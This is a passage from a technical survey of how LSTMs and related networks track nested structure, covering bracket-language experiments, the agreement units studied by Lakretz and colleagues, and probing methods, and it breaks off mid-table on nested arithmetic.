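This task does not require a stack. Just before the last bracket, exactly one bracket is open, so the network does not need to know the order of open brackets. It can keep one counter per type and find the counter that is not at zero. After `[()([])`, for example, the round count is 0 and the square count is 1, so the missing bracket is `]`. A network could also count the depth and remember the type of the last bracket that opened at depth zero.

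Suzgun and colleagues repeated the experiment with a four-unit LSTM, the same size as those that had failed on Dyck-2. It learned the task within a couple of passes through the training data and made no errors on the test strings. Its cells again seemed to be counting in some complicated way.

### Predicting every closing bracket

A harder version of the task requires predicting the type of a closing bracket anywhere in the string, when several other brackets may still be open. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, generated a million strings of 100 symbols with two bracket types and trained LSTMs on half of them. The error rate on the other half fell to 1% with about 20 units and 0.38% with 50. If the errors were independent, the 50-unit network would predict all 50 closing brackets correctly in about 83% of strings.

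Sennhauser and Berwick nevertheless concluded that the LSTMs had not learned the rules of the language, partly because of how much memory the networks needed. They measured the greatest depth a network could handle with at most 5% error, and found that the number of units needed grew exponentially with depth. It also grew exponentially with the distance between an opening bracket and its partner. A slot stack needs only a fixed number of extra units per level, and distance does not affect it as long as the forget gates stay at 1.

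Sennhauser and Berwick also left gaps in the training data. In one experiment, the networks trained only on brackets whose partners were 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on symbols away, and then had to close brackets at the distances in between. For networks with ten units, the error rate was on average 5.4 times as high at the missing distances as at the trained ones, and 5.9 times as high when the gaps were in depth instead. Larger networks had ratios of 8.1 to 14.3. The networks did worse still when the training data left out a random half of the distances or depths, or everything above a threshold.

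A network that pushed and popped brackets the same way every time would handle a distance of 4 after training on distances of 2 and 6, so these LSTMs probably relied on something else. But the experiment only shows what they learned from data with systematic gaps, and training on data without those gaps might produce a different solution.

The internal states of these networks resembled a stack more closely than their generalization did. Sennhauser and Berwick froze a trained network and trained a second model to recover earlier symbols from its hidden and cell states. For a 20-unit network, the second model recovered the type of the fourth-to-last bracket with an error below 1.8% when that bracket still mattered for later predictions. When the bracket's pair had already closed, the error was 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network therefore kept the brackets a stack would keep and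 was quickly losing the others.

The depth was much harder to recover. Even with 50 units, the estimate was off by 1.34 brackets on average. In a one-hot slot stack, the cell values add up to the depth, so a single weighted sum would recover it exactly. The error is therefore evidence against slots in these networks. The networks may have stored the depth so poorly because they only had to predict the type of a bracket already known to be a closing one. They never had to predict whether the string could end, which depends on depth.

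### Longer strings and deeper strings

In *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?*, Bernardy (2018) trained LSTMs on 102,400 strings of ten brackets, with five bracket types and a maximum depth of 5. Random guessing would get the type of a closing bracket right 20% of the time.

A 40-unit LSTM was at least 88% accurate at every position on strings of 16 or 18 symbols that were no deeper than the training strings. Bernardy then added five pairs of brackets around ten-symbol strings, which doubled the maximum depth to 10. Accuracy fell to about 60% near the point where the added pairs began to close, but rose to almost 90% at the end of the string. A 160-unit network had a similar dip.

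Bernardy suggests that the LSTM combined a count with a memory of the first bracket. The count would indicate when the last bracket was due, and the remembered bracket would determine its type. This explanation fits the high accuracy at the end, although Bernardy did not look inside the network for either component.

The LSTM did worst on brackets at the middle levels of nesting, which does not fit the stacks described earlier. A network with slots for only five levels would have nowhere to store the innermost brackets, so it should fail on those. A packed number loses the oldest brackets first, so a network that uses one should fail at the end of the string. *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb* reports that LSTMs processing nested sentences also did well on the outermost and innermost levels but poorly on those in the middle, and that a single unit carried the singular or plural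 marking of several nouns.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, separated the effects of length and depth more cleanly. They used the same strict scoring as Suzgun and colleagues, and trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. In one version the depth was unrestricted, and in the other it was at most 10 in both training and test strings. The LSTMs got the following percentages of strings right:

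| Test strings | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any depth, 2–50 symbols | 99.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| any depth, 52–100 symbols | 75.1 | 54.0 | 50.7 |
| depth up to 10, 2–50 symbols | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| depth up to 10, 52–100 symbols | 99.6 | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| depth up to 10, 102–150 symbols | 96.0 | 89.5 | 87.0 |

Doubling the length of the strings lowered performance by less than five percentage points when depth was limited to 10, but by 24 to 47 points when it was not. Longer strings tend to be deeper. A random balanced string of 100 brackets reaches a depth of about 11 on average, compared with 7 for one of 50. Most of the failure on long strings therefore came from their depth, though length still had some effect, especially with four bracket types.

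In another experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues kept the length between 2 and 100 and trained on depths up to 15. Accuracy fell gradually at test depths of 16 and above. A slot stack with exactly 15 levels would fail suddenly at 16. But if several networks each failed suddenly at a different depth, their average accuracy would also fall gradually.

They also checked for illegal predictions by having a trained LSTM generate every string it allowed up to length 10. It generated exactly the 1,619 correct Dyck-2 strings, including the empty one, so it had learned the language perfectly at these lengths, where the depth cannot exceed 5.

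### Many bracket types and few open brackets

Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs on samples from Dyck-(k,m), with 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of 3 or 5. They gave each network the number of units that their compact stack construction requires, which ranged from 6 to 100, and tested it on strings longer than any in training, by up to a factor of two. With two bracket types and a small depth, a network might learn a separate response to every possible stack, but this is much harder with more types.

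They scored only the type of each closing bracket. A prediction counted as correct if the right type received more than 80% of the total probability the network gave to closing brackets. They averaged the results over distances between opening and closing brackets, so that rare long distances counted as much as common short ones. After training on 20 million symbols, the error was below 10⁻⁴ for every combination of k and m.

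With 128 types and a depth of 5, there are more than 34 billion possible stacks. The training data contained 0.03% of them, and 31% of the stacks that occurred in the test strings. With 32 types, the figures were 15% and 58%. The networks therefore handled many stacks that were not in the training data.

This rules out a separate memorized state for each stack. It also suggests that the networks stored all five brackets, not just the top one, because every bracket in an unfamiliar stack must eventually be closed. To do this with so few examples, a network must reuse what it learned about one combination of brackets for another.

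Slots would allow such reuse, but other arrangements would too. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* proved that two layers of a state-space model, a recurrent network whose new state is a linear function of the old one, can track bounded nesting with a depth counter and some local memory, without simulating a stack. An LSTM could do something similar by remembering the latest opening bracket at each depth. After `([]`, the memory for depth 2 would still contain the square bracket, but the counter would be at 1, so the network would not use anything stored for depth 2. The forget gate for that depth would close when the next bracket opened there, whereas in the slot construction it closes when the old bracket is popped.

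Hewitt and colleagues speculate that their trained LSTMs perform stack-like operations, but they did not compare the gates with those in their construction, and no published study appears to have done so. A useful study would check whether the input gates show the slot pattern, and whether the matching forget gates close at a pop or at the next push. The networks trained on 128 bracket types would be good ones to test because they cannot have memorized every stack.

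### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in the size of the network, the depth of the strings and what counts as a correct answer:

| Study | Units | Bracket types | Depth of test strings | Scored on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | 4 | 2 | unrestricted | every prediction in a short string | at most 48.24% |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | 4 to 256 | 2 | unrestricted | every prediction in a short string | 99.5% |
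| Sennhauser and Berwick | 50 | 2 | unrestricted | type of a closing bracket | 99.62% |
| Bernardy | 40 | 5 | up to 10, after training on up to 5 | type of a closing bracket | about 60% at the worst position |
| Hewitt and colleagues | 6 to 100 | 2 to 128 | up to 3 or 5 | type of a closing bracket | above 99.99% |

Bhattamishra and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows to their more thorough tuning. They tried about 56 combinations of settings and reported the average of the best five, whereas Suzgun and colleagues reported ten runs with one combination. The scoring rule cannot explain the difference, because both teams required every prediction in a string to be right. They also used the same grammar, string lengths and number of training strings.

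Network size probably matters too. Bhattamishra and colleagues say their result also held within the limits Suzgun and colleagues used, and give eight hidden units as an example. But Suzgun and colleagues used eight units for Shuffle-6 and only four for Dyck-2.

With one bracket per pair of units, the eight-unit networks would have room for only four levels, and many strings of up to 50 symbols are deeper than that. If the networks handled those strings, they must have used their cells more efficiently than the slot construction does, perhaps by packing several brackets into one number. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave no separate accuracy for these networks, so this is a guess.

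Training data also affects which shortcuts work. Hewitt and colleagues made their longest training strings long enough to go from an empty stack to a full one and back at least three times on average. This kept a network from relying on a simple rule such as remembering the first bracket to predict the last. That rule was more likely to work on Bernardy's ten-symbol training strings, and the LSTM's high accuracy at the end of the deeper strings suggests that it used something like it.

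LSTMs did very well on strings nested no more deeply than those in training, provided the network was large enough. They did worse on more deeply nested strings, even when the strings did not get longer. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest limited precision or an unstable encoding of the stack as possible causes, but their experiments do not show which is responsible.

Scores based only on closing brackets do not measure whether the network can tell when a string may end, or when the maximum depth rules out another opening bracket. Hewitt and colleagues left out both abilities on purpose, because a counter can handle them. Their results are therefore strong evidence about memory for bracket types, but weaker evidence that the networks learned the whole language.

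### Restoring an earlier state

Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, tested the same kind of memory in state-space models by training small versions of Mamba-2 on sequences built from four commands. "Write" stores a 0 or a 1, "ignore" does nothing, "undo" cancels the last write still in force, and "read" requires the model to output the current bit. A write pushes a bit onto a stack, and an undo pops it. For example, if 1 is written, then 0, and then one write is undone, the correct answer is 1.

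An undo is the same symbol whichever bit it removes, so the network has to find that bit in its own state. With brackets, the closing symbol has the same type as the item it removes, and the network can use that type to update its memory, as the pop operation for a packed number does.

A two-layer Mamba-2 got 98.55% of sequences right at the training lengths of up to 50 commands, and 87.35% at lengths of 51 to 100. On a version of the task without undo, the same design scored 100% and 99.05%. Zhou then tested sequences with eleven writes followed by ten undos, all within the training length. Accuracy fell to 41.10%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

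Zhou concludes that the model had learned to flip the current bit at each undo instead of restoring the previous one. This works after writing 1 and then 0, but not after writing 1 twice. In 38.04% of the correctly answered sequences, the answer depended on bits that an undo had removed, which suggests that the model was not using a proper stack. But flipping alone does not explain the score of 41.10%. Ten flips return a bit to its starting value, so the model would answer with the last bit written, which would match the first bit half the time if the bits were random.

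Zhou also argues that the model had stored the earlier bits but could not retrieve them, because only 2.17% of the sequences it answered correctly showed a loss of older history. But the model was more likely to have kept the right bit in the sequences it answered correctly, so this figure is weak evidence about why it failed on the others.

The test was also much deeper than the training data. Only about one command in twenty was a write, so a training sequence of 50 commands contained about three writes on average and almost never contained eleven. The collapse therefore resembles the failures of LSTMs on unfamiliar depths. The result comes from a single random seed and a very small model. Zhou also notes that Mamba-2 may be unable to express the correct solution, because the proof for state-space models may not cover Mamba-2's simplified state update.

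Hartl and colleagues' counting scores for the xLSTM do not show how well it would do on such a task, because counts do not preserve the order of the bits. An ordinary LSTM with slots could solve it up to a fixed depth, because its pop works the same way whatever the top slot holds. Zhou did not test LSTMs, so we don't know whether they would learn this from the same data.

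## Agreement units and nested clauses

Ordinary text also requires a network to keep track of unfinished structure, such as a subject whose verb has not yet appeared. An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, so after "the boy near the cars" a network should predict "greets", not "greet". To do so, it must retain the information that "boy" is singular while it reads the plural noun "cars". Linguists call a noun like "cars" an attractor because it differs in number from the subject and is closer to the verb.

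*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) made agreement a standard test for LSTMs. Networks trained specifically to predict the verb's number were still right 83% of the time with four attractors between the subject and the verb. A language model trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues released an LSTM language model, with two layers of 650 units and trained on Wikipedia, that came close to human accuracy. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how this network keeps track of the subject and produced the most complete gate-level reading of a language model.

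### Two units that store number

Lakretz and colleagues generated sentences from fixed templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The network was right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They then ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn by setting its activation to zero, and repeated the test.

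Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, were the only ones whose removal consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to around chance. Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Words before the verb | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
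|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
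| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | – | 82% |

The last two rows contain no attractor, so the network also relies on these units when the verb is a few words away. Neither unit mattered much when there was one adverb or none.

Accuracy on "the boys near the car" fell to 48.0% once the store was removed. It would have fallen close to 0% if the attractor alone had determined the verb, so either other units kept some information about the subject or the remaining influences roughly cancelled out.

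On sentences from real text, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect, so it would have been easy to miss without the controlled sentences.

### The course of the gates

Before plotting the gates, Lakretz and colleagues worked out how the gates should behave if a single cell stores the subject's number. The table gives the ideal values for the singular unit. The candidate is negative because this network happens to represent a singular subject with a negative value.

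| Word | Candidate | Input gate | Forget gate | Cell state | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | -1 | 1 | 0 | -1 | any |
| near | any | 0 | 1 | -1 | any |
| the | any | 0 | 1 | -1 | any |
| cars | any | 0 | 1 | -1 | 1 |

The forget gate clears the cell at the subject and then keeps the new value. The input gate opens for "boy" and stays shut at the attractor "cars", so "cars" cannot overwrite the stored value. The output gate has to be open at the last word before the verb, because the network predicts the verb there. If the subject is plural, the input gate of the singular unit stays shut, which leaves its cell near zero.

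The recorded gates followed this pattern in both units, with the plural unit responding to plural subjects as the singular unit did to singular ones. The one exception was at the word after the subject, where the input gate had dropped but not yet closed. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

The recorded cell value for singular subjects was below -1 just before the verb. A single write into an empty cell cannot produce a value that low, since the input gate times the candidate is always between -1 and 1. Either the forget gate did not fully clear an earlier value, or the network wrote to the cell more than once, which the half-open input gate would allow.

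The weights from the two units to the output layer had opposite signs for singular and plural verbs, so a negative value in the singular unit raised the probability of singular verbs and lowered that of plural ones. The output weights of two arbitrarily chosen units did not separate singular from plural verbs in this way.

### A second memory for the latest noun

The network also stores number in a cruder way. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recover the subject's number from the cell states when the network read the subject, then applied the same classifier at every later word. They scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every answer is reversed.

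When the classifier used either of the two number units, its score stayed high until the verb. When it used all the other units, its score was high for a few words and then fell to around 0 at the attractor. A score of 0 means that the number was still easy to read from these units, but it was now the attractor's.

Ten short-range units were identified in the second layer. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten units (p < 0.01). The two long-range units almost always stored the correct grammatical number even when the network predicted the wrong verb form, so many of its errors may occur because the short-range units outweigh the correct signal from the long-range units.

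### What opens and shuts the gates

The number units need a signal for when to keep their contents. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues searched for units that track syntactic depth, which they defined as the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth is 6 at "teachers" and 2 at "are".

To separate a word's depth from its position, they chose words that evenly covered every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8, which gave 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences. A regression from the hidden states of all units explained 85% of the variation in depth in held-out sentences. Since depths were spread evenly from 3 to 8, this means a typical error of about two-thirds of a level, so the network represented depth well but not exactly.

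A few units had unusually large weights in this regression. On most tests with an attractor, removing these units together reduced accuracy more than removing random sets of the same size. The effect on "the boys near the car" was borderline (p = 0.052).

One of these units, number 1150, had an especially clear trace. Its cell value rose at the subject, stayed positive until the main verb and then dropped sharply. This also happened when a relative clause with its own verb came between the subject and the main verb, and in sentences with two intervening nouns and two intervening verbs. Unit 1150 therefore flags that the main verb is still to come, but doesn't count how many clauses are open.

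Its connections fit that role. Lakretz and colleagues compared the weights from unit 1150 with all the other recurrent weights into the same gates, measured in standard deviations from the average:

| Weight from unit 1150 to | Plural unit 776 | Singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| input gate | -16.2 | -7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so both units keep their stored values. When it turns negative at the main verb, the effect reverses and the number units can store the number of a new subject. The two number units also inhibit each other, which helps prevent both from being active at once.

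This reading explains how the network protects the number, but not how unit 1150 distinguishes the main verb from the verb of a relative clause. Some other part of the network must supply that information. The depth regression also picked out other units, but their traces were not easy to interpret and they had no clear connection to the number units.

### The same mechanism in Italian

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues repeated the search in an Italian LSTM of the same size, also from Gulordava's team. They trained 19 more networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

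The most important unit in the original Italian network, number 815, stored both singular and plural, with positive values for plural subjects and negative values for singular ones. Removing it reduced accuracy from 94% to 75% with a plural subject and a singular attractor, and from 98% to 95% in the reverse case. Removing a single unit did not reduce accuracy to chance in any of the 20 networks. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, removing the two most important units reduced accuracy to chance on average, and removing fewer than four was enough in every network.

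In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit showed the same pattern of gates as in English. Seven of these units stored both singular and plural, as unit 815 did, and the others stored only the plural. Having a separate unit for each number is therefore a feature of the English network, not of the mechanism in general.

As Lakretz and colleagues removed more units, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor fell to about 10%. Either agreement with the attractor or a general bias toward singular verbs would produce this result. A singular bias must have contributed, because the networks always did better on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor. A network that defaults to the singular needs to store the subject's number only when it is plural, which may be why many of the networks had a plural unit and no singular one.

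Gender worked in much the same way. Italian adjectives agree with the subject in gender. Removing three units brought accuracy on gender agreement close to chance, and the network did not default to either gender.

### Why a second subject should be lost

A sentence can have two subjects waiting for their verbs at once. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", the network must store "keys" for "are" while it stores "man" for "holds". Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, argue that the mechanism is already occupied when the second subject arrives, so the network should get the outer verb right and the inner one wrong, even though the outer subject is further from its verb.

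A unit such as 815, whose cell is positive for plural and negative for singular, can hold only one subject's number. In the English network, the singular unit is free when the outer subject is plural, so it could in principle store the inner subject's number. But unit 1150 keeps the singular unit's input gate shut too. Even if both units did switch on, they would indicate that one open subject was singular and one plural but not which came first, which is the same problem as telling `([` from `[(`.

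The prediction applies only when both subjects are open at the same time and the inner subject is separated from its verb. If the inner verb follows its subject directly, the short-range units can supply the number.

### The test on nested sentences

The Italian study tested these conditions with four sentence types, using 4,096 sentences of each. In "successive" sentences, the first subject's verb comes before the second subject, while in "nested" ones the second subject appears before the first has its verb. The table gives English translations of the examples and the results for sentences whose two subjects differed in number. For successive sentences, the results are for the second verb only.

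| Type | Example | Network | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| short successive | The son says that the boy loves | almost no errors | few errors |
| long successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | almost no errors | few errors |
| short nested, outer verb | The son that the boy observes **avoids** | above chance | fewer errors than on the inner verb |
| short nested, inner verb | The son that the boy **observes** avoids | above chance, with many errors | more errors than on the outer verb |
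| long nested, outer verb | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves **avoids** | above chance | fewer errors than on the inner verb |
| long nested, inner verb | The son that the girl next to the fathers **loves** avoids | below chance | just above chance (p = 0.028) |

Adding "next to the fathers" was enough to lower the network's accuracy on the inner verb from above chance to below it. The network usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, which it had stored, whereas a network that had only lost the inner subject's number would have scored near chance.

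The trace of unit 815 is consistent with this. In successive sentences, it returned to zero after the first verb and then stored the number of the second subject. In nested sentences, it kept the number of the outer subject throughout, including at the inner verb. The second most important unit also stored only the outer subject's number, but less reliably.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, ran the nested tests on the English LSTM. On long nested sentences, the model was again above chance on the outer verb and below chance on the inner one. But on short nested sentences, it made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, with error rates above 20% in every condition. The long-range store therefore does not always preserve the outer subject's number.

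The English failures have a second possible cause. The LSTM was below chance when the outer subject and the attractor were both plural and the inner subject was singular, and when all three numbers were reversed. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", the long-range store contains the plural of "keys", and the short-range units have just switched to the plural of "cabinets". Both favor the incorrect "hold" over "holds". The Italian results are better evidence that the occupied store causes errors, because a mismatch between the two subjects increased errors on the inner verb more in long nested sentences than in short ones.

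Transformers, which have no cell state or gates of this kind, failed in a similar way. Several versions of GPT-2, a transformer language model from 2019, made almost no errors on the inner verb of short nested sentences but fell below chance in one condition of the long ones. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports that six more recent language models also did worse as nesting deepened. So the pattern of errors alone cannot show that an LSTM has a single store. The evidence for one comes from ablations, gate traces and a prediction made in advance, taken together.

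### Comparison with human readers

Lakretz and colleagues showed the same types of sentence to 61 Italian students, one word every half second. Each student read 540 sentences. A third had a verb with the wrong number, a third were correct and the rest were fillers, many with other kinds of mistake. The students pressed a key when they noticed something wrong, and a wrong verb that they missed counted as an error.

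Like the network, the students made more errors on nested sentences when the two subjects differed in number, and this effect was larger on the inner verb than on the outer one. This matches the first prediction from the network. The second prediction was that lengthening the inner clause would further increase the effect on the inner verb. The students made somewhat more errors when the clause was longer, but the increase in the effect was not significant.

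The two tasks differ slightly because the network chose between two verb forms before it read the verb, while the students judged a verb they had just seen. A student who pressed the key for every sentence would have missed no errors, so 50% is a less natural chance baseline for missed errors than for a choice between two verb forms. The comparison is more convincing as evidence of which verbs were harder than of whether people performed above chance.

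Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may have a similar limit one level higher, so that they can keep track of two subjects separated from their verbs but not three. Readers do tend to accept sentences such as "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", even though the verb for "the nurse" is missing.

### An artificial language with deeper nesting

Deeply nested clauses are rare in ordinary text, so a network trained on Wikipedia has little reason to learn to store several subjects. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, removed this limitation by generating their own training text. Each sentence had a series of nouns followed by the same number of verbs in reverse order, with filler words in between. A sentence with three levels had the form

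noun 1, noun 2, noun 3, verb 3, verb 2, verb 1,

where each verb agreed with the noun of the same number. Without the fillers, this is a string of opening brackets of two types followed by their closing brackets.

The grammar nested another clause with one probability and added a filler with a second, so depth and length could vary separately. Three values of each probability gave nine training sets of a million words. The team trained six kinds of network on them: simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs, an LSTM variant designed to favour hierarchical structure, and two kinds of network with an external stack. The tests used depths from 1 to 10 and up to 32 fillers between neighbouring nouns and verbs.

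All six kinds generalised to longer gaps between subject and verb than in training, mostly in sentences with a single subject. For example, an LSTM trained on sentences with at most 16 fillers in a row could handle 32. None of the six generalised systematically to deeper nesting. The LSTMs also did poorly on some combinations of depth and length within the range of their training data.

The LSTM with an external stack was almost perfect within its training range and handled longer gaps at depths below 4, but it too failed on deeper sentences. A network with a stack does not necessarily learn to use it in the same way at every level.

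The LSTMs were most accurate on the innermost verbs, and some also did well on the outermost verb when sentences were nested too deeply for them to handle the middle verbs. The LSTM trained on the deepest and longest sentences continued to show this pattern beyond depth 5. The Wikipedia network's units would produce the same pattern, since the short-range units store the latest noun and the long-range units store the first.

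### One unit and three nouns

Lakretz and colleagues then ablated the units of that LSTM one at a time. Removing any single unit had little effect on the innermost verb, so several units must store the latest noun. Removing unit 23 hurt accuracy on most of the outer verbs. At depth 3, for example, it lowered accuracy on the middle and outermost verbs to near chance or below when their subjects were singular.

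With plural subjects, no single ablation had such a large effect until depth 5, where other units were responsible. Those units also had a smaller effect at lower depths, so unit 23 was not the only place where the network stored grammatical number. If the network tends to predict plural verbs when unit 23 is silent, it would still be right about plural subjects.

The team plotted the unit's hidden value separately for each combination of singular and plural nouns. With one noun, the value differed between singular and plural all the way to the verb. With three nouns, there were eight traces. Just before the innermost verb, they separated by whether the third noun was singular or plural. Before the middle verb they separated by the second noun, and before the outermost verb by the first.

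The network still kept information about the earlier nouns. After the third noun, the main components of the hidden states showed a large difference for that noun and smaller ones for the two before it. Lakretz and colleagues call this code "fractal-like" and suggest that it could be a general way to implement a stack. The code resembles the packed number described earlier.

The code was fragile. With two nouns and 12 fillers in each gap, unit 23 no longer distinguished singular from plural first nouns just before the outer verb. It would have to retain that distinction for 38 words, compared with 8 when the gaps have two fillers. If a cell's forget gate were 0.95, it would keep 66% of a stored difference after 8 steps but only 14% after 38. A difference already reduced by a later noun would then be easy to lose. The same network coped with 32 fillers when there was only one noun, so gap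 length alone cannot explain the failure.

The traces do not prove that unit 23 stores all three nouns. Other units could hold the earlier nouns and pass each one to unit 23 shortly before its verb. Removing unit 23 would cause errors in either case, so ablation alone cannot show whether the unit stores the nouns or only relays them. Examining unit 23's forget gate and the recurrent weights into its candidate would help distinguish the two cases, because an LSTM can pop an item from a packed number only through the candidate.

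### A stack, fixed slots or something else

The networks trained on Wikipedia track agreement with one protected store for the grammatical number of the outer subject and one unprotected store that every new noun overwrites, not with a stack. Lakretz, Dehaene and King compare the protected store to the single "HOLD" register of the augmented transition network, an early sentence parser design that also had trouble with two dependencies open at once.

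The protected store resembles the first slot of the slot construction in that the subject's number stays in the same cell until its verb arrives. But a slot stack would open another slot's input gate for the second subject, and no unit in these networks was found to do that reliably. A slot stack would also use its output gate to keep the outer subject's number out of the hidden state while the inner subject was on top. Unit 815 remained active in the hidden state at the inner verb, where it could only favor the outer subject's number. This would explain why the Italian network made errors even on short nested sentences, although its short-range units held the right number.

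The LSTM trained on the artificial language comes closer to a stack, since it stored the grammatical numbers of three nouns and used them in reverse order. It did this only for sentences with shallow nesting and short gaps, and it probably stored the numbers in a packed code instead of separate slots. The largest component of its cell states also rose and fell like a counter, so the network may have combined a count of open clauses with a less reliable memory for their subjects.

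In the Wikipedia network, too, depth information was much easier to find than a second stored subject. The depth regression shows that the network represents nesting, but a counter is enough to track depth, so the regression is not evidence of a stack.

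## Probing for depth and for stack contents

The depth regression on natural sentences was a probe. Probes can find information that a network spreads over many cells and that plots of single cells miss. How to interpret a successful probe depends on the vector it reads, the quantity it predicts and how much of the computation the probe does itself.

### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network, runs it on a set of strings and saves an activation vector h after every symbol. Each vector gets a label that the researcher computes from the string, such as the current depth. A linear probe then gives each possible label a score, using

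$$
\text{scores} = Wh + b,
$$

and predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b. The researcher measures accuracy on strings that the probe has not seen. It is important to split the data by string and not by position, because neighbouring positions in one string have very similar states and a probe could memorise them.

Most researchers prefer linear probes because these compute only weighted sums, so they canndo little of the computation themselves. An LSTM's output layer and gates also begin with weighted sums of the hidden state, so if a linear probe can recover something from the hidden state, the network can probably use it at the next step. This inference does not extend to the cell state, which reaches the gates only through tanh and the output gate.

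### Hidden state or cell state

In Hewitt and colleagues' slot construction, an open bracket with another above it on the stack stays in the cell state but disappears from the hidden state. With two brackets open, a probe would therefore identify the type of the bottom one perfectly from the cell state but do no better than guessing from the hidden state. Someone who probed only the hidden state would conclude that the network had forgotten the bracket.

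The choice between probing the cell state and the hidden state also matters for a counter. Suppose one cell holds the depth exactly and its output gate is open. If depths from 1 to 10 are equally common, a linear regression on the cell value explains all of the variation in depth, but a regression on the hidden value explains only about 35%, because tanh maps all depths above 2 to a narrow range.

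Probing the hidden state and the cell state separately is more informative than probing only one of them. In a slot stack, a covered bracket should be readable only from the cell state until the bracket above it closes, when it should become readable from the hidden state too. Sennhauser and Berwick joined the two states into one vector before probing, so their results cannot show whether this happened in their LSTMs.

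In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) probed the parts of an LSTM separately. They used the two-layer model, trained on Wikipedia, in which Lakretz and colleagues found the number units, and trained ten probes to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over the words of a sentence, where guessing would score 0.50.

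| Activations | Lower layer, model right | Upper layer, model right | Upper layer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell state | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| hidden state | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| gates | 0.68–0.69 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.60–0.61 |

The hidden state was almost as informative about the subject's number as the cell state, so this network did not hide that number the way a slot stack hides covered brackets.

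Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each word position from the subject to the verb, then tested every probe at every position. Probes trained at the subject did poorly on later words, although probes trained on those later words could still find the subject's number there. The network apparently stored the number in one form at the subject and in another form afterwards. The same problem could arise in a network trained on brackets. In a slot stack, a probe for the top bracket trained only on strings of depth 1 would read slot 1 and fail at depth 2, where the top bracket is in slot 2. A probe's training strings therefore need to cover every depth at which it will be tested.

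### Two strategies for nested arithmetic

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used probes to decide between two procedures that a network might be following. Their networks read fully bracketed sums such as `(5 - ((2 - 3) + 7))` and had to output the value. They probed a GRU with 15 units, the best of 20. They trained it on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers and tested it on expressions with up to nine.

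Both procedures keep a result and a mode, which determines whether they add or subtract the next number. The result starts at 0 and the mode at +.

| Symbol | Recursive strategy | Cumulative strategy |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | save the result and the mode, then restart with 0 and + | save the mode |
| a number | add or subtract it, depending on the mode | add or subtract it, depending on the mode |
| `+` | set the mode to + | leave the mode unchanged |
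| `-` | set the mode to - | reverse the mode |
| `)` | restore the saved mode and result, then add or subtract the inner result | restore the saved mode |

The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and combines the results when the bracket closes. The cumulative strategy adds every number to one running total straight away, with the sign it will have in the final answer. On the example they proceed as follows, with the most recently saved item last:

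| Read so far | Recursive: result | Recursive: saved results | Cumulative: total | Cumulative: saved modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(5` | 5 | 0 | 5 | + |
| `(5 - ((2` | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | +, -, - |
| `(5 - ((2 - 3` | -1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | +, -, - |
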